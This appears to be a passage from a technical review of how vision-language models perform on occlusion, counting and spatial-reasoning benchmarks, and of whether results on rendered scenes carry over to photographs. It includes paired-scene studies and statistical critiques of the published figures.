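Four models are too few to settle the matter, and the halves differ in more than realism. The photographs contain six times as many objects, and the models counted them much worse even without a box. Pothiraj and colleagues also chose the best of ten prompts separately for each model, half and condition, so the wording may differ between images with and without the box. When they let models retry after unusable replies, with less random sampling, the box's effect on Molmo in the synthetic half rose from 9.3 to 13 points.

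The models inferred hidden objects poorly. Judging by the average object counts, a program that counted every visible object correctly and ignored the rest would have an error of about 13% on the covered photographs and 16% on the covered synthetic pictures. None of the four models had a lower error on the photographs, and only GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL did on the synthetic pictures. CountGD, a specialised counting program that ignores hidden objects, had an error of 10.34% on 149 of the covered photographs.

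Much of the models' error came from the visible objects. When Pothiraj and colleagues gave three of the models the coordinates of the visible objects as text, the average error on covered photographs fell from 25.7% to 17.3%. Adding the coordinates of the hidden objects reduced it to 10%. With the box in place, the models also chose the correct pattern from rectangle, triangle and circle in 69% of the synthetic pictures, about twice the rate of guessing.

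### Objects pasted into photographs

Black boxes rarely cover objects outside tests. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced O-Bench, which uses more natural covers. The researchers started with photographs in which the target object was fully visible. GPT-4o suggested an object that might plausibly appear in the scene, such as a sailboat in front of a building, and an image generator produced it on a transparent background. Software pasted it into the photograph at ten random sizes and positions, and GPT-4o picked the most convincing version. People then reduced 40,000 of these pictures to 1,365 by rejecting those that looked unnatural or hid too much of the target for anyone to recognise it.

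The 4,588 questions cover five tasks: judging whether one named object partly covers another, judging whether an object is partly hidden, choosing the description that fits its complete appearance, inferring facts from that appearance (such as how many tyres a truck has), and estimating what fraction of the object is hidden. The overall score is the average accuracy over the five tasks, and random guessing would score 35%.

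The best of 22 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62.2%, while three volunteers who each answered 500 questions averaged 89.6%. Many models scored close to chance even when asked only whether an object was partly hidden. Claude 4 Opus got 51.4% of these questions right, compared with 96.7% for people. Most models tended to answer that nothing was hidden.

Estimating the hidden fraction was the hardest task. The models chose among four neighbouring ranges, each five percentage points wide, and averaged 27.3% accuracy, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People scored 79%. An application that needs this fraction should therefore not rely on these models to estimate it.

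Larger models were not reliably better. InternVL3 improved by 5.2 points between 14 and 38 billion parameters, but the larger version also had a vision encoder about 20 times as large. It scored 51.2% at 38 billion parameters and 51.0% at 78 billion, and Qwen2.5-VL's score fell slightly between 32 and 72 billion. Liu and colleagues suspect that the vision encoder limits performance. If it misses the faint edge where one object disappears behind another, a larger language model can't recover it. They didn't test this by changing the encoder alone.

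Reasoning before answering raised scores by about five points in all three models where it could be switched on and off. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 54.5% to 59.6%, still 30 points below people. Claude 4 Opus with reasoning scored 51.2%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash without it, so reasoning made less difference than the choice of model.

The models also got worse at choosing the right description of the target's complete appearance as more of it was hidden. Their average accuracy fell from 57.3% with less than 20% hidden to 36.8% with at least 40% hidden. Part of this drop may come from the questions, because the wrong descriptions differ from the right one mainly in the hidden part. A heavily covered object therefore leaves less evidence for choosing between them. People got 91.3% of these questions right overall, so most of them can be answered, but Liu and colleagues don't give people's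 accuracy for the heavily covered objects alone.

### What newer models add

There appear to be no published CAPTURE or O-Bench scores for the strongest models of 2026. The reported gaps between models and humans on both tests therefore come from models from 2024 and 2025, and today's gaps could be much smaller.

*Counting Through Occlusion* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2025) extended CountGD to reconstruct what the network would have registered behind the cover. On CAPTURE's photographs, this reduced the mean absolute error by 28.79%. A related measure that gives more weight to large errors barely changed, from 41.6 to 41.3, so the largest errors probably remained. The program also receives the location of the cover and marked examples of the object to count, whereas a VLM gets only the picture and the question. Arib and colleagues point out that CAPTURE contains only regular patterns, while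 hidden objects in ordinary scenes often follow no regular pattern.

The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) reports that the best VLMs often match or beat specialised counting programs when the prompt tells them to locate the objects first. That fits the large improvement from coordinates in CAPTURE. A newer model is not automatically better at occlusion, so a buyer has to test it. On *VB* (2026), a test of whether models can judge what is visible in a picture, GPT-4o from 2024 scored 0.728, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.727) and more than GPT-5 (0.625). GPT-5 declined to answer 78 of the 300 questions, compared with 16 for GPT-4o, which may explain some of the difference.

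### Realism and control

The designs make different trade-offs between realism and control. The table also includes the rendered rooms of Zhang and colleagues for comparison.

| Test | What covers the object | What the tester controls or knows | What is artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnould and colleagues, cards | Other rendered cards | Number and spacing of cards, camera, light | The whole scene |
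| Pothiraj and colleagues, photographs | A black box | The same photograph with and without the box | The box |
| Pothiraj and colleagues, synthetic | A black box | Number, shape, colour and position of objects | Everything |
| Liu and colleagues | A generated object | The exact hidden fraction | The covering object |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rendered furniture | The exact hidden fraction in a fixed room | The whole scene |

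A photograph of a natural heap is more realistic than any of these, but it doesn't record what lies behind the front objects. *Reasoning-Driven Amodal Completion* (2025), a study of software that fills in the hidden parts of objects, therefore uses real pictures to test the software on varied scenes and synthetic ones to check its results against exact answers.

The black box in CAPTURE is easy to recognise as a cover because it has a uniform colour and sharp edges, and the prompt mentions it. The masks that Saxena and colleagues laid over photographs have a similar weakness. When one bracket lies on top of another, both have the same colour and texture, so a model first has to find the boundary between them. CAPTURE results can therefore show whether a model continues a pattern, but they show little about whether it can separate similar objects in a heap.

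The pasted objects in O-Bench look more natural but cast no shadows on the scene, because Liu and colleagues deliberately left every pixel outside the new object unchanged. Shadows can help a viewer see that one object is in front of another, but they can also be mistaken for edges. O-Bench's lightly and heavily covered targets also appear in different photographs, so the drop in accuracy between them may have causes other than occlusion.

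Rendered scenes include shadows and let the tester slide one object over another in small steps. For the bracket belt, a tester could render a heap, then render each bracket again with the others removed to measure how much of it was hidden. People could check which brackets can be counted from the picture, and the tester could score the model on those. Questions about buried brackets would need a separate score, with "can't tell" as an accepted answer.

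## Spatial reasoning in rendered scenes

Suppose the factory also uses its bracket counter to tell a robot arm which bracket is nearest the red tray. If the model picks the wrong bracket, it may have missed the right one because that bracket was too far from the camera or mostly covered, or it may have detected every bracket but compared their positions badly. A closer camera or a tidier belt would help only with the first problem.

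### Separating seeing from working out positions

A tester can find the cause of a spatial error by asking the model what an object is, where it is, and how it relates to another object in the same scene. A model that can't name a distant bracket probably has too little visual detail. If it names and places two brackets correctly but gets their relation wrong, it had enough detail and made its mistake in comparing them.

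A model's scores for placing single objects can also be used to predict its score on relations between objects. If a model puts an object in the right row 90% of the time, and its errors on two objects are independent, it places both correctly 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). It should therefore correctly report how many rows apart they are in at least 81% of the pictures. A much lower score means the model is failing at something other than locating the objects. The calculation holds only if all the questions concern the same scenes.

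Arnould and colleagues asked all three kinds of question about chess pieces, but used separate sets of pictures. To test location, they put one piece on a 4 × 4 board and asked for its row and column in two questions.

| Model | Correct row or column | Average error, in rows or columns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 0.17 |
| Mistral 3.1 | 82% | 0.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52% | 0.77 |
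| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 30% | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29% | 2.63 |

Locating a piece and naming it are different skills. GPT-4.1-mini located 98% of the pieces here but named only 70% of them in the naming test without distance changes. That makes sense, because telling a bishop from a pawn takes more visual detail than seeing that a square is occupied.

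The ranking of the top models is uncertain because the paper's text contradicts its table. In the text, GPT-4.1 locates pieces more accurately than GPT-4.1-mini, with average errors of 0.21 and 0.48 respectively.

Llama 4 Scout answered 29% of these questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. It was wrong 71% of the time, so its wrong answers were off by an average of 2.63/0.71 = 3.7 rows or columns. An answer on a four-row board can be off by at most three, which confirms that Scout often named squares that don't exist. The same calculation gives 3.3 for Gemma 3 4B, so it must also have named squares that don't exist.

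When Arnould and colleagues placed a single card on a 3 × 3 grid on the poker table, Scout again named columns that did not exist, so its habit of assuming a full-size chessboard can't fully explain the error. GPT-4.1 did well at the edges of that grid but worse in the middle, perhaps because a card at the edge can be located without counting.

### Two pieces on a full board

In the relation test, the model had to say how many rows apart two pieces were on an 8 × 8 board. GPT-4.1 was accurate when both pieces were in the same row, but its accuracy fell quickly with distance and reached zero at four rows or more. It tended to underestimate the distance by about one and a half rows. Scout never answered more than four, and its answers were about three rows too low when the true distance was six or seven.

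If GPT-4.1 had located each piece as accurately as it did on the small board and then subtracted correctly, it would have been right at least 69% of the time (0.83 × 0.83). Its score of zero suggests that it failed to work out the relation between the pieces. This isn't proof, because GPT-4.1 may locate single pieces less accurately on an 8 × 8 board, which has more rows to count. Asking it about single pieces in the same 8 × 8 pictures would settle the question.

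The zero is also an imprecise estimate. The test had 50 pictures, and if the script placed the pieces at random, about 16 of them had a distance of four rows or more. Getting none of 16 right is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 19%.

The wording may have contributed as well. "Distance" can mean the number of empty rows between two pieces, which is one less than the difference between their row numbers. This reading fits Scout's errors, which centred on −1, but can't explain errors of three rows. The paper's appendix also prints the single-piece question under this test. That is probably a copying mistake, but if the models did receive that question, the test didn't measure how well they judge relations between pieces.

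### Depth and height in three kinds of picture

*DH-Bench* (Azad, Jain and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on similar tasks in flat drawings, 3D renders and photographs. The models had to order objects from front to back, or towers of blocks from shortest to tallest. In the flat drawings, shapes partly covered one another. The 3D scenes were rendered in Blender and resembled those in CLEVR. The 43 photographs showed office objects, with numbers marking the regions to compare. The table gives the scores on multiple-choice questions.

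| Model | Flat drawings | 3D renders | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 25.5% | 35.2% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 38.5% | 60% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 28.8% | 28.0% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.0% | 36.2% | 48% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 25.0% | 39.4% | 40% |
| Average of all 17 | 23.4% | 30.2% | 46.1% |

Models from 2023 and 2024 scored much higher on questions about depth and height when the images were photographs rather than synthetic scenes. Azad and colleagues suggest that this is because companies such as OpenAI train their models on large private collections of real images. The number of answer options may also explain part of the gap. Three objects can be ordered in 6 ways and five objects in 120, and some of the synthetic questions offered all 120 orders, so a model that guesses would score far lower on those. On true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4o scored only 56.7%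 on the flat drawings and 52.4% on the 3D renders.

Model rankings are a better guide to whether synthetic scores carry over, because the number of options affects all the models alike. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.08 between the 3D renders and the photographs, and 0.60 between the flat drawings and the photographs. The 3D renders would have been almost no help in choosing a model for office photographs, even though they look more like photographs than the drawings do.

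A likely reason is that the questions refer to objects in different ways. Questions about the photographs and many of the flat drawings use numbers printed on the image, while questions about the 3D scenes use colours and materials. A model that reads small numbers badly would do poorly on both the drawings and the photographs. There were also only 100 questions about photographs, so each of those scores has a margin of error of about ten points.

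*Understanding Depth and Height Perception in Large Visual-Language Models*, the published version of the study by Azad, Jain and colleagues, renamed the synthetic part GeoMeter and left out the photographs. It added human scores of about 91% on the multiple-choice questions and 98% on the true-or-false ones. The researchers also gave nine of the models simple questions about lines, shapes and their positions, and all scored between 86% and 100%. The models could evidently see the shapes, so poor vision is unlikely to be why they had trouble ordering them.

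Height was harder than depth. In the 3D scenes, GPT-4o gave the right order on 52% of the depth questions but only 25% of the height questions, compared with 97% and 84% for people. Some towers stood on a black block that didn't count towards their height, so a model could compare the tops correctly and still be wrong. But this explains little of the gap, because GPT-4o's scores with three towers differed by only about two points between scenes with and without the block. Instructions to reason step by step raised scores only slightly.

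One weakness of true-or-false questions is that some models tend to answer "true". When Azad and colleagues made every statement about depth false, the accuracy of the open model Fuyu-8B fell from about 52% to 15%, while GPT-4V's fell only from 54% to 49%.

### Adding one difficulty at a time

*Spatial457* raises the difficulty in steps, so that a tester can see which demand lowers the score. It contains 1,000 rendered pictures of vehicles in realistic outdoor settings and about 28,000 questions. The hardest questions require an object's full 6D pose, which is three coordinates for position and three angles for rotation. For example, the model may have to say what lies to the right of a wagon from the wagon's point of view, which could be the left side of the picture.

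The last column of the table corrects for guessing. It is 0% if GPT-4o did no better than a random guess and 100% if it did as well as people.

| Level and task | Guessing | GPT-4o | People | GPT-4o between guessing and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Describe one object | 33% | 74% | 90% | 73% |
| 2: Compare or count several objects | 33% | 63% | 87% | 56% |
| 3: Use left, right, front and behind as the camera sees them | 33% | 56% | 85% | 44% |
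| 4: Judge which object covers another | 22% | 48% | 83% | 43% |
| 4: Judge which way objects face | 19% | 42% | 85% | 36% |
| 5: Predict a collision | 21% | 38% | 82% | 29% |
| 5: Use left and right from an object's viewpoint | 19% | 37% | 80% | 29% |

GPT-4o's accuracy halved between the easiest and hardest questions, but part of that drop reflects the lower chance of guessing the hardest questions correctly. After correcting for guessing, questions about occlusion were no harder for GPT-4o than questions about 2D position in the image, but questions about orientation were clearly harder.

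Other models had different weak points. The researchers measured the share of its accuracy each model kept when they added a new demand. GPT-4o kept 87% when the new demand was 3D location and 77% when it was orientation, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 72% for location and 85% for orientation. These shares include lucky guesses, so they exaggerate the losses where the new demand also made guessing harder.

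The first level tests whether a model recognises the objects. GPT-4o got a quarter of these questions wrong, so some of its later errors must come from mistaking one vehicle or colour for another. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, scored 45% on them, not far above guessing. Its 24% on the viewpoint questions is therefore weak evidence about its spatial reasoning. In one example the researchers examined, GPT-4o identified the right objects but misjudged which way they faced.

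The researchers also asked about orientation in indoor photographs, marking each object with a red box. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 44% on the renders and 41% on the photographs, GPT-4o 42% and 39%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 38% and 39%. The open model Qwen2-VL-7B dropped from 34% to 27%, while people improved from 85% to 93%. It is encouraging that the three larger models scored similarly on renders and photographs, but the photographs show different objects and the questions are simpler, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

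Photographs are also a poor source of test questions about orientation. In two large photo collections, more than 70% of the objects face roughly the same way, so a model could score well by always naming that direction. With rendered scenes, the tester can make objects face every direction equally often.

### Scenes or lists of objects?

In *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?*, Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, on a similar question. Each model answered the same 3,034 questions, and trained annotators scored all 18,204 answers. The scores differed sharply between tasks.

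| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Say which objects become fully visible if one is removed | 15% | 44% |
| Find the fewest objects to remove so that another is fully visible | 9% | 44% |
| Say what would be visible through an object if it were transparent | 6% | 44% |
| List the objects with a visible reflection | 2% | 7% |
| Swap two objects to reach a given left-to-right order | 68% | 97% |
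| Reach such an order with one or more swaps | 53% | 93% |

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the models can identify what a scene contains but not how it is arranged in depth. Left-to-right order is visible in the flat picture, whereas questions about removing objects require working out which objects are behind others. Most models scored similarly on the three occlusion tasks despite their different wording, so a problem with one question is unlikely to explain the results. All the models reasoned before answering, so a lack of time to reason is not the obvious cause either.

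However, the gap between the tasks is probably smaller than the scores suggest. Four objects form only six possible pairs to swap, so a random guess would be right about 17% of the time. An occlusion answer got credit only if it listed exactly the right objects. If a model judged each of three objects correctly 80% of the time, it would get the whole list right only 51% of the time (0.8³).

The reflection test detects whether a model checks the picture instead of relying on what usually happens. That is useful to know, but the test may not measure whether the model understands reflections, which is a different ability. Each picture showed seven objects on a shiny surface, and annotators erased two of the reflections in Photoshop. A model that knew that shiny surfaces reflect whatever stands on them would list all seven objects and be marked wrong.

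The pictures came from an image generator rather than a 3D program, so no scene file recorded what stood behind each object, and annotators judged this by eye. Maheshwari and colleagues argue that flaws in the pictures can't explain the results, because models did well on the swapping tasks with pictures from the same generator. But a slightly wrong edge or shadow could mislead a model about depth without affecting left-to-right order. The team plans to repeat the removal and reflection tasks with real photographs, which would be a better check.

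Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model trained for use in robots, correctly answered 14% of 200 questions that Gemini 3.1 had got wrong. The sample left out every question that Gemini 3.1 could answer, so this score doesn't show that robot training fails to help.

### Where the depth information might get lost

To find out whether the occlusion errors began in seeing or in reasoning, Maheshwari and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smallest of the six models. They took 163 of its wrong answers and replaced part of the picture's internal representation with noise, which made the model's original answer less likely. Then they put back the undamaged values at one stage of processing at a time and measured how far the answer recovered:

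S = (p_restored − p_noise) / (p_clean − p_noise)

Each p is the probability of the first word or word fragment of the original answer. S is 1 if the repair undoes all the damage and 0 if it has no effect. S was close to 1 throughout the vision encoder, fell to between 0.15 and 0.30 in the merger, which compresses the vectors into visual tokens, and returned to 1 at the first layer of the language model.

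The researchers infer that the merger makes depth information unavailable to the language model. If so, these are failures of perception, and longer reasoning could do little to fix them. But the experiment tracked the model's original answers, all of which were wrong, so it shows which stages carry the information behind a wrong answer, not where the information needed for the right one is lost. Tracking the correct answer, or repeating the test on questions the model got right, would be more informative.

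### Learning from synthetic pictures

Training on artificial scenes may improve models' performance on photographs, even if the models score poorly on such scenes. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) trained five models on about 1,300 pictures, each showing one flat shape on a black background. The models had to identify which of nine regions, such as "top left" or "center", contained the shape. The researchers then tested them on new shapes and on 8,548 questions about photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes.

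| Model | New shapes, before | New shapes, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67% | 100% | 45% | 65% |
| Molmo | 62% | 96% | 37% | 58% |
| Qwen2-VL | 61% | 99% | 39% | 60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42% | 100% | 30% | 43% |
| CLIP | 12% | 100% | 22% | 22% |

All four VLMs improved on photographs, three of them by about 20 points. Most of the gain took only 130 training pictures. The only model that didn't improve was CLIP, which matches pictures with captions and doesn't generate text. LLaVA-NeXT's gain varied widely between training runs. Adding three irrelevant shapes to each training picture raised LLaVA-NeXT's score on photographs to 54% but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's from 65% to 60%.

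Rizzoli and colleagues also report that synthetic training beat training on the full set of 161,000 questions about photographs. That comparison is weak because the training runs on the full set largely failed. LLaVA-NeXT, for instance, gave only empty replies afterwards. A fairer comparison uses the same number of photographs, balanced across positions and kinds of object. With that training, LLaVA-OneVision scored 64% and Qwen2-VL 61%, almost the same as with synthetic training. Molmo did worse with photographs (45%) and LLaVA-NeXT did much better (67%).

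The models may have learned, in part, where the researchers draw the lines between regions. Before training, they often answered "top" or "bottom" for objects in the middle of the left or right side. A person might also call an object a little above the middle "top", so some of these errors could come from using a different convention. Learning the researchers' convention would raise the score on photographs without improving the models' vision.

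These results suggest that some of what models learn from synthetic pictures carries over to real ones. But synthetic tests can predict performance on photographs only if the models that score higher on synthetic pictures also score higher on photographs, and a benefit from training doesn't establish that.

Before training, the five models ranked in nearly the same order on the synthetic test and on photographs. Only Molmo and Qwen2-VL, whose scores were very close, swapped places. After training, every model scored between 96% and 100% on the synthetic test, too narrow a range to distinguish them, while scores on photographs ranged from 22% to 65%. LLaVA-OneVision and CLIP both had perfect synthetic scores, yet one was almost three times as accurate as the other on photographs.

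## Rebuilding rendered scenes in the real world

Most comparisons so far set renders beside photographs of different scenes, so a difference in scores may not be due to rendering. CAPTURE's photographs, for example, contain six times as many objects as its synthetic pictures. Paired scenes largely remove this doubt because the render and the photograph show the same arrangement from the same position.

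### Eighty chess scenes on a real board

Arnould and colleagues checked their counting test this way by rebuilding 80 rendered chess scenes, ten for each number of pieces from one to eight, with a real board and pieces. The correct answers came from the scene records. Eight models counted the pieces in each render and each photograph under six combinations of preamble and answer format, so each model gave 480 answers per image type.

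For each model, the researchers averaged the results at each number of pieces and correlated the eight averages for renders with the eight for photographs. They used Spearman's rank correlation and Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the pairs of values lie on a rising straight line. Both were above 0.99 for six models. Gemma 3 4B had 0.93 and 0.91, and Gemma 3 12B had only 0.64 and 0.75. Arnould and colleagues conclude that synthetic results are a "strong proxy" for real-world counting in structured tasks.

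The paper is inconsistent about what these numbers measure. The main text refers to a correlation between "predictions", which could mean the models' counts, while the appendix refers to accuracies. The number of successful models also varies. An early passage puts six of the eight above 0.9, but the detailed scores put seven there, and the appendix lists only five above 0.99, omitting Llama 3.2 Vision.

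The size of the correlations is a clue to whether the researchers correlated average counts or accuracies. With eight levels and no ties, swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the rank correlation to 0.976, so a value above 0.99 requires the same order in both sets. Average counts would easily meet this requirement, because they rise with the number of pieces for any model that can roughly count. Accuracies would be less likely to meet it, since each rests on only ten scenes and chance could easily swap two similar levels, though ties at 100% would help. But Gemma 3 12B's low score is hard to explain if the researchers correlated counts, unless a few wildly wrong answers distorted its averages.

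### What a correlation of 0.99 leaves open

Suppose the numbers do describe counts, and a model gives these answers:

| True count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for the render | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Answer for the photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The correlation between the two rows of answers is 0.99, but the model is right on every render and on only three of the eight photographs (37.5%). It misses one piece whenever the real board holds four or more. These errors barely change the correlation, because a constant difference between two sets of answers does not affect it.

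Correlating accuracies has a similar weakness. Suppose a model's accuracy on renders falls in equal steps from 100% with one piece to 65% with eight, and its accuracy on photographs falls in equal steps from 90% to 20%. The correlation is exactly 1, although accuracy falls twice as far on photographs. Accuracy falls in both versions because fuller boards are harder to count, and two sets of numbers that fall steadily correlate strongly.

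Averaging also hides disagreement about individual scenes. If a model counts seven of ten boards correctly in each version, it may have failed on the same three boards both times or on a different three. If it failed on a different three, the results match on only four boards. The appendix describes a further analysis that correlates results across the ten scenes at each number of pieces. This is better at detecting such disagreement, but the correlation is undefined when a model gets all ten scenes right, as the paper's main text reports for GPT-4.1 on renders with up to five pieces.

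The most important gap is that Arnould and colleagues report no photographs with added blur, at varying distances or with overlapping objects. Their check supports the claim that a fuller board is also harder for these models in the real world. It doesn't test whether blur, distance or overlap harms their performance as much in photographs as in renders, which a buyer who relies on a stress test needs to know.

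### Measuring whether a drop carries over

A tester can answer that question by photographing every arrangement twice, once under easy conditions and once under hard ones, and comparing the drops:

Δ = (R_easy − R_hard) − (P_easy − P_hard)

R is the accuracy on renders and P the accuracy on photographs. If blur lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% on renders and from 85% to 65% on photographs, Δ is 30 − 20 = 10 points, which is how much the rendered test overestimates the harm. A Δ of zero means that the drop is the same on renders and photographs, even if the model scores lower on one of them throughout.

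Measuring Δ precisely takes more scenes than measuring a single accuracy, because Δ combines the chance errors of four scores. Suppose blur turns 25% of answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right in both versions, a drop of 20 points. If blur affects answers on renders and photographs independently, 80 arrangements give Δ a margin of error of about ±16 points, nearly as large as the drop. With 200 arrangements, the margin is about ±10 points. Either margin is smaller if the same scenes tend to go wrong in both versions.

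Scene-by-scene agreement is also useful, but it should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If a model is right on 90% of the renders and 90% of the photographs, its results will match on about 82% of the pairs even if its errors in the two versions are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agreement of 85% would then be poor evidence that failures on the renders predict failures on the photographs.

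*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of software for drone cameras, proposes a rule for ranking models that takes chance into account. The rule compares one model's lead over another on synthetic pictures with its lead on real ones, each with a 95% interval. If both intervals exclude zero, the preference is preserved when they favour the same model and reversed when they favour different models. If either interval includes zero, the comparison is unresolved.

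### A rebuilt room and a rebuilt car

Researchers were rebuilding rendered scenes before current VLMs existed. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) tested ResNet-18, a small image classifier, in a real studio room for which they had a 3D model. They picked ten renders of each object in various positions and orientations, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They recreated each render in the room, using a phone app to match the view, and photographed it.

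The classifier was right on both versions or wrong on both in 85% of cases. Half of the chosen renders were failures, so agreement would have been only 50% if results on the photographs were unrelated to results on the renders. The 85% figure is therefore stronger evidence than it would be in most tests. The researchers also define a negative predictive value, the share of failures on renders that recur in photographs, which is the most important number for a tester looking for weak spots.

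Agreement tended to be lower for metallic objects, such as a hammer and a drill, than for a bowl, a mug and a sandal. Scanning a real object doesn't capture how its surface reflects light, so the researchers adjusted the textures by hand. A factory that renders steel brackets could have the same problem.

The experiment also shows why pairing matters. ResNet-18 recognised a bowl in 17.5% of simple renders against a white background, compared with 84% of the photographs of bowls in ImageNet, a standard collection. This unpaired comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rendering, because one bowl on a white background differs from a varied collection of bowls in many other ways. When Leclerc and colleagues compared matching scenes, the bowl was among the more reliable objects.

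Sorokin and Friedl (2026) did the same with a VLM system in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*. They tested a BMW prototype that answers questions about the inside of a car, such as whether the driver wears a seat belt. They rebuilt 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle, with three people as drivers and a doll as the baby. Three annotators confirmed by majority vote that every pair of rendered and real pictures showed the same scene. The system processed each picture three times, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer for each of 12 features.

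The system's answers for render and photograph were both right or both wrong in 89% of the comparisons. For features such as the driver's gender and emotion, they disagreed only about 2% of the time. The system often misread luggage partly hidden behind the front seats and a black belt on a black shirt. Stress tests examine difficulties like these, but the high overall agreement may be due in large part to the easy features.

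The 89% agreement is also for single features, whereas the study's main test counts a scene as a failure if any feature is wrong. If the disagreements were independent, only about a quarter of the scenes would agree on all 12 features (0.89¹²). The true share may be higher, because disagreements can cluster in a few difficult scenes. Some disagreements may also be unrelated to rendering, since the system was only a little over 90% consistent when shown the same picture again.

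Making the renders look more like photographs helped slightly. Sorokin and Friedl transferred the style of a real picture to the renders, which raised agreement by 2.6%. Image generators could add more realism, but in preliminary trials they moved the driver's arms or shifted the viewpoint, so the pairs no longer matched.

Testers can also build pairs by starting from the photograph. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) describes a method for reconstructing real driving scenes in a simulator. Object detectors scored only 47.5–57.6% as high on the reconstructed frames as on the originals. Slightly misplaced objects can cause part of such a gap, so testers should check how well the positions match before attributing the gap to the renderer.

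None of these three studies measured Δ. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) comes closer. It covers 44 vision models and 1,000 original pictures. Each picture was given 18 computed corruptions, and was also photographed on a screen under 54 conditions and as a print under 162, so computed and physical damage can be compared on the same picture. However, a screen or print is flat, so it can't reproduce blur that varies with the depth of the scene, or one object sliding in front of another.

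Collecting the missing photographs would not take very long. Rebuilding the car scenes took up to six hours in total, or about seven minutes per scene. At that pace, 200 arrangements of brackets would take about 23 hours, and taking a second, out-of-focus photograph of each would add little time.

### The same answer for different reasons

*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) distinguishes between a render that looks like its real counterpart and one that leads a model to the same output. Neither kind of match guarantees that the model used the same evidence in both images. A model that counts brackets might rely on crisp shadows in the renders and on outlines in the photographs. Its counts would agree until the tester softened the light in both, which would make the counts less accurate only in the renders.

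*Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) looks for such differences by using explanation software to find the parts of each picture that determine a model's output, then comparing those parts across the pair. On 2,126 matched pairs from KITTI, a collection of real driving scenes, and its computer-generated copy, this method revealed discrepancies that comparing outputs had missed. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested three driving systems and found that neither similar looks nor similar outputs reliably indicated that a system relied on similar evidence in both pictures. Neither study tested VLMs that answer questions, and explanation software can be wrong, but the results are still a reason to test the hard conditions directly instead of assuming that agreement on easy pictures will extend to hard ones.

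### When a trend is enough

Buyers often just want to know which model to choose, so the order of the models matters more to them than the exact scores. The chess correlations don't show that rendered tests get this order right. Arnould and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each model, across different numbers of pieces, so two models could each have a correlation of 1 while the one that does better on renders does worse on photographs.

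Most evidence on whether rendered images and photographs rank models in the same order comes from unpaired pictures. *Task Me Anything* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 models on photographs, on rendered scenes of objects on a table, and on plain grids of separately rendered objects. Results on photographs correlated at 0.79 with the table scenes and 0.85 with the grids, so the more realistic scenes were no better as a guide. The two synthetic tests correlated at 0.99 with each other, perhaps because they use the same library of 3D objects, but that agreement isn't evidence about how models perform on photographs.

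*RealityBench* provides the best comparison for current models. It tested 22 models on three matching questions, using renders and photographs of different scenes. The table shows how a buyer would have fared by choosing the top model on the renders.

| Question | Rank correlation | Best on renders (score on photographs) | Best on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a tape measure | 0.68 | Claude Opus 5.5 (35%), GPT-6 Sol (33%) | GPT-6 Astra (44%) |
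| Name the visible side of a car | 0.79 | Claude Opus 5.5 (96%), GLM-5.3 Flash (92%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (96%) |
| Judge how severe damage is | 0.63 | Gemma 4 31B (59%), Claude Sonnet 5 (59%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (69%) |

On two of the questions, the buyer would have lost about ten points, though chance may explain part of that. Individual models can also score very differently on renders and photographs. GPT-5.6 Terra read the tape correctly in 18% of renders and GLM-5.3 Flash in 4%, but on photographs GLM scored 27% and Terra 10%. GLM's 27% excludes 54 of the 133 readings because its replies hit the length limit. Counting those as wrong would give it about 16%, too close to Terra's score to tell which model did better. The comparison also uses only renders clear enough to answer the question, so it doesn't show whether the models would rank in the same order under blur.

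In the drone study by Zhi and colleagues, synthetic pictures preserved the ranking of systems in one test but not in the other. Four systems that search for road debris all scored lower on synthetic pictures than on real ones, but their order stayed the same. In the other test, all four conventional detectors scored higher on synthetic pictures, and the order reversed in three of the six pairs. The researchers did not check whether chance could explain those reversals, and they made their synthetic pictures with image generators instead of a 3D program.

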